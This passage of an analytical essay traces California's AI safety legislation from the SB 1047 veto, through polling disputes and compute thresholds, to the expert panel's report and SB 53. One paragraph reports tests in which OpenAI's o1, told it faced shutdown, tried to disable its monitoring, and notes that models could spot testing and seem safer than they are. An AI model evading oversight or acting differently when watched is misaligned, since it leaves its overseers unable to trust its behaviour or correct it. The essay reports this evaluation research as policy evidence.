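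In August, AIPI polled voters on Anthropic's proposed amendments but described them unfairly. 17 percent agreed with the position it attributed to Anthropic, that companies should be liable "only" after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards beforehand. But Anthropic's July letter had accepted that the state could sometimes act before any harm, and nobody asked voters about that proposal.

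Support for the bill rose from 59 to 65 to 70 percent in AIPI's own polls, but the first increase may not mean that the public was warming to it. Between July and early August, opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent, because fewer people said they were unsure. Among those who took a side, support slipped from 75 to 72 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

### What a fair question could establish

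Dean Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote their September questions together after critics objected to the earlier polls. This is a good way to remove slanted wording, because each author will notice phrases that favour the other. Their first question listed safety protocols, audits, certificates of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power and harm open-source AI, and after that the supporters' argument about dangerous uses. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 53 percent were in favour.

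The universities had no apparent stake in the bill. USC's *State poll* (2024) found slightly lower support, at 57 percent, and much lower opposition, at 15 percent. In that poll, the joint poll and AIPI's first two, between 71 and 79 percent of those who took a side supported the bill. Californians who heard a reasonable description of the bill therefore clearly leaned towards it. Gandhi was right about that, even though his 77 percent came from a one-sided question.

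It is less clear how legislators should have used the result. A poll can show whether people would accept some loss of innovation in return for precautions against a disaster, but not whether the tests would work or whether $100 million was the right threshold, since respondents had learned of the bill a minute earlier. Pollsters could have measured the effect of wording directly by giving a random half of one sample the Chamber's description and the other half the sponsors' description, but none of the eight polls did this.

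Answers about who should regulate AI depended just as much on wording. The Chamber's poll offered a simple choice between federal and state policy, and people preferred federal policy by 51 percent to 25. Ball and Colson asked whether California should take the lead if Congress didn't act, or leave the matter to the federal government to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In their poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead and 34 percent did not. Lofgren and Wiener were arguing about much the same thing, since they made different assumptions about whether Congress would act.

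Judging by the joint poll, Pelosi's opposition probably carried more weight with Democratic voters than the endorsement of two Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio. When the poll gave only the arguments on each side, 61 percent of Democrats agreed with the supporters. Another question named Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the opponents, and Elon Musk, Hinton and Bengio among the supporters. Agreement with the supporters then fell to 50 percent among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans, going from 46 to 47 percent. The two questions also summarised the arguments differently, so the names may not account for the whole drop.

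## Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom strongly hinted at his decision on 17 September 2024, at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. On stage with the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). An Associated Press report, ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, quotes him more broadly as saying that the bill "can have a chilling effect on the industry".

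He also said he was weighing the demonstrable risks of AI against the hypothetical ones. TechCrunch and Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) both paraphrased this remark, so the words may not be exactly his. But he made his preference clear enough when he told the audience "I can't solve for everything" and described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

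Traders on Polymarket, a betting site, cut the chance that Newsom would sign the bill from 46 to 20 percent that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, used the drop to test the claim about a chilling effect. If investors had expected the bill to damage the AI industry, shares in companies such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips, should have risen as its chances fell. They barely moved, either that day or on the first trading day after the veto.

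This test can only rule out a large effect. If investors had thought the law would take 4 percent off Nvidia's value, a 26-point drop in the law's chances should have raised the shares by about 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. The share prices of giant companies are also weak evidence of the law's effect on startups or open-source developers.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

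Newsom vetoed the bill twelve days later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate using thresholds for cost and computing power, rather than an evaluation of "the system's actual risks".

Nobody can evaluate the risks of a model that does not exist yet, which is one reason to set a threshold based on computing power instead. Heim and Koessler (2024) gave other reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how many operations a model will take before they start. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Developers can't easily evade the threshold by using less computing, because with the same methods, that produces a less capable model. A threshold also spares small companies, since computing is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations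 at about $70 million.

The link between computing power and danger is much weaker. More computing tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Because each link is imperfect, the overall link is weaker still. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between computing power and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call computing power a "very crude proxy" for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then basing most of the safeguards on tests of those models.

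SB 1047 roughly followed this pattern. It required developers to assess whether a model above the thresholds was dangerous, rather than presuming that it was, and what counted as reasonable care depended on the risk. Newsom was therefore wrong to present thresholds and actual risks as alternatives. He could have objected that some duties, such as the annual audit, applied no matter how harmless the model turned out to be.

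He had a stronger point when he wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so. At Heim and Koessler's price, a general chatbot that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train costs $140 million. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less computing than general-purpose models, so a model that suggests changes to the proteins of viruses might take 2 × 10^24 operations and cost $1.4 million. The bill would have covered the chatbot, however limited its abilities, but not the biology model, even if that model could help someone design a deadlier virus.

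Supporters of the bill had a partial answer, which was that a specialised tool is most useful to people who already know how to work with viruses, while a capable chatbot might guide a beginner through a whole project, including how to use the specialised tool. This is a reason to regulate the chatbot first, but not to ignore the biology model. President Biden's executive order on AI had set a separate threshold for biology models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense, because data quality matters more for these tools and many organisations could afford to train one.

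Lawmakers could have reduced the problem without abandoning thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the European Commission can add models below that threshold, and developers can try to show that a model above it is safe. The final version of SB 1047 allowed neither, and no state agency could have lowered its $100 million minimum training cost to cover cheaper models.

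Newsom also argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Lawmakers who think they have solved a problem may neglect the rest of it. But he gave no evidence that Californians would react this way, and the same objection applies to any law that addresses part of a problem, including the deepfake bills he had just signed. The veto also left the chatbot and the biology model without the bill's safeguards.

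### Reasoning models and DeepSeek's R1

Newsom's case against thresholds grew stronger after the veto. Ord (2025) estimated in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2025 and about $6 million in 2026. SB 1047 would have required safety testing from the first developer to reach that level, but not from developers who matched it cheaply two years later. Still, the early tests might have given some warning of what the cheaper models would be able to do.

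A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them might be far less capable than the best models by then, although the bill's minimum training cost would have excluded some.

Reasoning models created a different problem because SB 1047 counted only the computing used in training. These models work through a question at length before answering, and tend to do better the more computing they use at that stage. OpenAI announced o1, an early and influential reasoning model, in September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk.

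Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two, measured in powers of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × increase in computing per answer

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual computing for each answer, the model might perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training would have used only a hundredth of the bill's threshold.

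In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's cost threshold. Anyone with enough hardware could download R1 and decide how much computing to use for each answer.

Ord's rule has limits. Many methods stop helping after a certain point, and extra computing helps most when a model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. So the problem is probably more serious for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, which are hard to test without a laboratory. Users also have to pay for the extra computing, and Ord thinks this could make open models less dangerous than equally capable ones that need little computing to run.

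Heim and Koessler had predicted in 2024 that improvements made after a model's main training were unlikely to let it skip several generations. If Ord is right, they were too confident. They had also accused the researcher Sara Hooker of lacking nuance in her criticism of thresholds. Hooker had called the relationship between computing and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this judgement, which has held up well. Newsom could have cited her work in his veto message, but he cited no research on thresholds.

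*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends thresholds as a first screen for potentially capable models. But none of the threshold rules it compares imposes any duty based on the computing a model uses after training.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) also provides direct evidence about small models, though it concerns lesser harms than those in SB 1047. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar abuses. Ten older Nvidia chips, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would have been more than enough for any of them. Puri acknowledges that models this small have not been fully proven capable of carrying out such campaigns successfully.

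This supports Newsom's claim that small models can be dangerous. It also suggests that lowering the threshold alone would be a poor remedy, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures used more computing than any of the campaigns did.

### Where people use a model

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

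Newsom's reasoning resembles Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications. A small model that helps run a power grid can do more damage by failing than a huge one that answers customers' questions, and a regulator can tell the difference only by looking at how each is used. This is a good argument for rules on the use of AI in power grids.

But SB 1047 was largely about people who might use a model to attack a power station, and Newsom's approach, like Ng's, would do little to stop them.

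Newsom also exaggerated the bill's effect on basic functions. The bill would have imposed duties on the company that trained a covered model, but none on a shop that used the model to answer customers.

After the veto, Mowshowitz and Dean Ball, who had disagreed about the bill, both warned that rules on how AI is used might also burden small firms more than SB 1047 would have. Ball pointed out that one of Newsom's orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

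### The missing "empirical trajectory analysis"

Newsom's least clear objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how AI models' abilities had changed and were likely to change. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), a press release issued the same day as the veto, said a new panel of experts would help develop such an analysis.

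In Newsom's defence, nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations rather than at a tenth or ten times that number. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that the risk at any level of computing was very uncertain. The tests for dangerous abilities were also immature, as many of the bill's opponents had said.

Wiener replied that some of the world's leading AI minds had helped to craft the bill, so it was "patently absurd" to suggest that it had no empirical basis. Citing these experts is an appeal to authority and does not show what evidence they used. A better reply is that researchers had studied trajectories for years and found that the computing power used to train AI models grew about fourfold a year from around 2010, and that models' errors fell fairly predictably as it grew. These findings did not show when a model would become dangerous, but the test records that SB 1047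 required would have helped people find out.

Newsom did not meet his own standard of work "rooted in science and fact". His warning about small models was a prediction, and he gave no evidence for it. The example he cited of such work was guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing.

Newsom emphasized evidence of "demonstrable" risk, but he also said California should not wait for a catastrophe. These positions are consistent only if tests can demonstrate a risk before it causes harm. In that case, he and Wiener disagreed mainly about whether the tests were good enough.

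### What Newsom accepted

Newsom conceded a lot to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that California needed safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe consequences for "bad actors". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, or who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. A state law might well be justified, he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He thus rejected much of the case for federal control made by OpenAI and several House Democrats.

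He therefore accepted the safety experts' warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, although he did not mention extinction or loss of control, but he rejected the remedy that many of them supported. His view of their evidence is less clear. He apparently thought it was strong enough to justify safety protocols, but not to decide which models needed them. He did not call anyone a doomer or question the experts' competence, funding or honesty, so his veto gave people no reason to trust them less.

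Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, likewise observed that Newsom did not deny in his message that the bill was a serious attempt at regulation. They work for the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had just joined Newsom's panel, so they may have been inclined to read him generously. They added that existing law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. The veto left that duty in place, but developers had to work out for themselves what it meant.

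Mowshowitz found Newsom's concessions hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill mainly required developers to write and follow safety protocols. Newsom's specific criticisms concerned which models and uses the law should cover. He did not object to the audits, the whistleblower protections or the shutdown requirement, all of which lawmakers could have applied to a different set of models.

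### Small models and small firms

In September Newsom had worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers. He did not mention them in his veto message, and faulted the bill for leaving out smaller models, the kind startups and universities can afford to make. Pelosi nevertheless thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out the contradiction, since the exemption for small models was meant to exempt small companies.

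Many people did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it was not comprehensive enough. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California really thought so. Mowshowitz argued that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed, which is plausible given how strongly startups opposed the narrow one.

Newsom's two positions can be reconciled, because a rule about high-risk uses could leave most startups alone and still apply to a cheap model that designs viruses. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* argued similarly that Newsom disliked the bill's design and had not simply found it too weak. Ashwinee Panda called his remark about small models prescient, because developers were learning to transfer the abilities of large models to small ones. But under such a rule, a startup that made the virus model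 would face the kind of burden that Newsom had worried about in September, and he did not explain how he would weigh that burden against the danger.

### Lobbying, Pelosi and presidential ambition

Most of the bill's supporters thought Newsom vetoed it for political reasons, and some of the facts behind this explanation are well documented. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Jeremy White and Lara Korte, 2024) reported that opponents had hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article, named one such lobbyist, Jason Kinney, who worked for Andreessen Horowitz. Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates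 on major tech bills* (2024). So had several other technology executives and investors.

These facts show that opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to keep them happy, but not that he would otherwise have signed the bill. Conway had supported Wiener too, and Wiener wrote the bill anyway. Newsom had also signed a law that year restricting addictive social media feeds for children, over Chamber of Progress's objections.

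Concern for California's economy could have led Newsom to veto the bill even without lobbying. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that technology causes bigger swings in the state's income tax revenue than any other industry, and that Newsom was "quite risk-averse". He had twice vetoed bills that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks.

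Pelosi is close to Newsom and praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. Besides the speculation about her daughter's rivalry with Wiener, critics pointed to her family's investments. An opinion article in The Guardian noted that her husband held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson replied that she owned no shares and was not involved in the transactions. The rivalry or the investments might explain why Pelosi opposed the bill, but they don't show what she told Newsom or whether it influenced him.

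The claim about presidential ambition is also an inference. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. But Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate at the time, so Newsom probably wouldn't run for years. Polls also showed that voters liked the bill. Ambition could still have favoured a veto, because donors who had fought the bill were more likely to remember his decision than voters who had barely heard of the bill.

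Newsom's office said he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, though its list contains 18. The blog Astral Codex Ten said he was using them to draw attention away from the veto. The press release did give the new panel and the signed bills more prominence than the veto. But Newsom had said before the veto that he preferred narrower bills, so signing these was consistent with his stated views.

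The best evidence against Newsom's official explanation is that he did not ask for changes to the bill. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the Legislature. But when Newsom vetoed the latest truck bill the same weekend as SB 1047, he said he had offered its supporters several amendments. If the absence of specialised biology models had been decisive, he could have asked Wiener to add them. His concern about the industry, which he had expressed in September, is a more likely reason for the veto.

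Newsom's own comments suggest that he may have been unsure whom to believe. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had listened backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued about whether he should sign. Days before the veto, he described SB 1047 as a rare bill "where it depends on who the last person on the call was". Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have thought a veto was safer when so many people in the industry called the bill dangerous.

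Goldman's five sources of evidence do not include how recently an expert called. If Newsom meant the remark seriously, lobbying could have affected his decision without anyone asking him to return a favour, because the side with better access could call him more often.

### How each side reacted

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", but welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California should help reduce them. The sponsors were harsher in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the decision a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's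 money and influence.

Dan Hendrycks said it was disgraceful that many opponents had spread misinformation instead of debating the facts. He had a point about the prison claim, but his own side had also made mistakes about the bill's text. Gary Marcus, who had defended the bill against Li's essay, told KQED that amendments had weakened the bill and that its value was mostly symbolic. He thought the veto would signal to companies that probably nobody would make them fix any chaos they caused.

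Opponents of the bill were delighted by the veto. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, praised Newsom's leadership, and Conway offered to help him design a regulatory framework. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* welcomed his call for regulation based on evidence and approvingly quoted the phrase about trajectory analysis. But it used Newsom's message to support its case against the bill without addressing his view that California should act before a catastrophe.

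Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step", and welcomed the news that Newsom also wanted to find the right rules. But some supporters of the bill warned the industry that it would regret defeating such a limited measure. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicted that the next attempt would be much worse for AI companies and that Hollywood's actors' union would help shape it.

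## The expert panel Newsom appointed and the law that followed

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to prepare the expert analysis he said the bill lacked. Li had publicly opposed the bill. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither had played a prominent part in the fight over the bill.

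The panel's leaders therefore included a known opponent of SB 1047 and no known supporter. The wider group was more mixed. Joseph Gonzalez, who had helped lead the academics' letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had backed the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. Reviewers have less influence than authors, but the panel did hear from both sides before it published anything.

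In December 2024, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) described the plan for the panel on frontier AI models. Its leaders would review the research, circulate a draft and invite written comments. The draft came out on 18 March 2025, and the public had three weeks to respond. The panel received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, business and nonprofit groups. Its summary of the comments did not identify who had made them, so readers could not tell whose objections had led to changes.

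The draft was easy to praise because it endorsed no bill. CalMatters quoted praise from a technology trade association and from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, though he wanted more specific proposals. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group, complained that the draft's main advice to California was to wait and see.

### What counted as evidence

The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June and drew much of its account of the risks from an international scientific report that Bengio had led. It divided the risks into two groups. There was already clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations. The evidence was growing but still unclear for large job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of human control.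 Some experts thought the second group of harms was decades away, while others thought they might come within months.

Legislators therefore faced what Bengio's report called an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early might prove useless or unnecessary, but if legislators waited for proof, it might be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that would produce better evidence, such as compulsory disclosure and incident reports. Supporters of SB 1047 could have argued that the bill's test records would do the same.

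The panel also argued that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. The principle is sound, but the example makes AI forecasting seem more reliable than it is. Physicists can calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, while the panel itself described methods for testing AI models as "nascent and ad hoc".

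The panel adopted one test that opponents of SB 1047 had favoured. It told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Zoe Lofgren had relied on research into marginal risk.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Because direct evidence was scarce, the panel turned to history. Researchers had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s, but the internet's designers had built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and it disabled or infected 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix once the internet was a commercial network.

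The other two main cases concerned companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming quite accurately, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should draw on an industry's expertise but have outsiders check its claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". They added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Some commenters still thought the comparison unfair, since AI companies had voluntarily published safety policies and reports on their models.

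A more serious problem is how the panel chose its cases. In all three, the early warnings proved right. The panel's shorter examples, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, were of regulation that worked. None concerned a feared disaster that never came or a rule that did more harm than good. A legislator can learn from these cases that ignoring a correct warning can be very harmful, but not how often early warnings are correct.

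### Changes since the veto

The strongest part of the report for supporters of regulation was a short section on developments since September 2024. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. One of them, o3, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

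Bommasani and colleagues also described signs that models could deceive the people testing them. When testers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that it would be shut down and was being monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. Models could often detect when they were being tested, so a test might make them look safer than they were. The panel considered these behaviours harmless for now.

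Most of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, which many of SB 1047's opponents had called too immature to support a law. The panel shared some of those doubts but still took the results seriously. That seems reasonable, since a poor test can justify closer scrutiny of a model even if it cannot establish whether the model is dangerous.

### The panel's recommendations

The panel wanted companies to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. It cited a transparency index on which the leading developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks. It also wanted outsiders to assess the models and the law to protect independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service let them ban people who look for safety flaws.

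Existing whistleblower laws mostly covered reports of illegal acts, so Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report other dangers, such as the release of a model against a company's own safety policy. They also raised the possibility of protecting contractors. They proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle.

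The panel's advice on thresholds supported part of Newsom's veto. The panel said lawmakers should not rely on computing power alone, though they might use it as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler had recommended. It also warned against thresholds based on a company's general size, because DeepSeek had shown that small firms could build influential and potentially risky models. In principle, it preferred to judge a model by its test results or its effects on society, but it conceded that neither method was ready. The panel also made a small mistake about SB 1047, describing the bill's threshold as $100 million in training costs and leaving out the 10^26 operations.

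The panel had ended up close to SB 1047's sponsors on most points. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that the recommendations "mostly mirrored" what Newsom had just vetoed, but noted that the report contained no serious discussion of legal liability. Bommasani and colleagues did mention lawsuits, mainly as something companies could avoid by being open about safety. They did not recommend a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

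### Whether this was a trajectory analysis

When the report came out, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the panel's task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. Little in the report fits this description. It gives a few trends, such as growth in the computing used for training, and describes nine months of recent progress. It does not estimate when models might become dangerously capable. It says that experts disagree about whether future progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that there is some evidence for each view.

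The report is better described as a careful review of other people's research, followed by policy advice. That may have been the best anyone could do in nine months, but it makes the veto harder to defend. Researchers had already measured the growth in computing when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the panel concluded that lawmakers could act without knowing the trajectory. If the panel's report was enough to base a law on, a similar review could have been enough in 2024. By September 2025, Newsom's office was calling the report an "empirical, science-based analysis", without the word "trajectory".

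### How SB 53 took shape

Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and create CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. On 8 July 2025 he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. His office's announcement the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, quoted the panel's finding that evidence of the risks had grown.

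A week later, an Assembly committee strengthened the bill. According to the California Assembly analysis of 16 July, the committee's amendments required annual outside audits from 2030, which would give the new auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not need to have that ability.

Lawmakers made most of the cuts in the last weeks of the session. They removed the audits at the end of August, and by 5 September they had also taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly analysis of 11 September says lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had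 all taken part in the discussions. His staff would not say who had asked for which change.

| | SB 1047, final text | The panel's advice | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Do not rely on computing power alone | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
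| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish safety practices | Publish and follow it |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No recommendation | No ban on release |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | Independent assessment | Disclose any use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown ability | Required | No recommendation | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider covering contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
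| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | None given | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | None given | Up to $1 million |

SB 53 lets each company decide how good its safety plan should be. A company with a weak plan complies with the law if it publishes the plan and follows it. Anthropic had asked for similar freedom in July 2024, but had offered to accept liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 did not add that liability, so in this respect it required less of companies than Anthropic had proposed.

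Ordinary negligence law still applied, and SB 53 may have made it easier to use. Transformer pointed out that published safety plans could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. A company that did much less than its competitors would find it hard to justify the difference to a jury.

SB 53 does little to address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it left out smaller models. The new law uses the same computing threshold and adds a test of company revenue, although the panel had warned against judging developers by size. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can change them.

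### Why some opponents accepted it

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), included a joint statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who wrote that the law "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify". Their wording had to be cautious because lawmakers had just deleted the audits that would have provided much of that verification.

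SB 53 left out the liability for misuse and the kill switch that Li had objected to in 2024, so she could welcome it without changing her mind about either. Dean Ball, another early critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 would not settle the public's worries about AI but might still be "worth doing".

Companies also had less to object to, since most already published safety policies and reports on their models. Anthropic supported the bill, and Google took no public position. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reported that opponents now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public.

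The trade associations were harder to satisfy. In *Statement from Ahmad Thomas, CEO of SVLG*, the head of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had thanked Newsom for convening the panel, but the group later opposed SB 53, as did Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations wanted further changes, even though one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had praised the panel's draft in March.

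### The case that SB 53 gave up too much

Critics thought Wiener had given up the most important parts. Transformer wrote that without audits, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify", because the state would probably learn of a broken promise only if an employee reported it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have read a company's full safety protocol, but SB 53 let companies withhold trade secrets and gave the state no power to check what they had removed. The late amendments also narrowed the incidents companies had to report, which Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called a safety loophole.

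The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for a disaster that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per life. That figure is slightly misleading, because the fine punishes a company for breaking the law's rules on disclosure and safety plans, and victims could still sue for their losses. But $1 million is trivial for companies of this size, so the law depends heavily on their concern for their reputations.

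Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, used the panel's phrase "evidence-generating policy" to argue that SB 53 would produce the evidence for stronger rules later. This is a good defence of the reporting duties, but a less convincing defence of dropping the audits, which would also have produced evidence.

### Messengers, evidence or smaller demands

Newsom had already accepted in 2024 that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the panel clearly helped persuade him to accept a law about it in 2025. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the panel's report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI. Li's support for safety rules was also more informative than another letter from Bengio would have been, because she had opposed the previous bill. But her panel had taken much of its account of the risks from Bengio's report, so by Goldman's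 reasoning the two were not fully independent sources.

Wiener was still the bill's author, and Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were still sponsors, but the Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation had been the critics' main target. The replacement may have made the bill easier to defend, though nobody has shown that it changed any votes. The panel had also recommended outside assessments, but its authority was not enough to keep them in the bill.

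Better evidence made the warnings harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it cannot explain why lawmakers weakened SB 53 between July and September. Nothing had happened to make the risks look smaller, and better evidence should have led lawmakers to strengthen the bill.

SB 53's smaller demands explain more of why it became law. Lawmakers removed the provisions that Li and the companies had disliked most, making many of the cuts in direct response to opponents. Support grew in the Assembly, which passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 of the year before. The most important change was that the governor's office helped to negotiate SB 53, whereas Wiener said it had not engaged with him over SB 1047. Newsom now had a bill he had influenced, and he could justify it with a report from experts he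 had chosen.

Outside audits returned a year later, in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and a second bill. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* described the two as setting the country's first standards for independent audits of AI. SB 813 had proposed voluntary testing when Bengio and Hinton endorsed it in 2025, so the state framework did not necessarily require annual audits, which SB 1047 would have done.

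## How the predictions of 2024 compare with events through 2026

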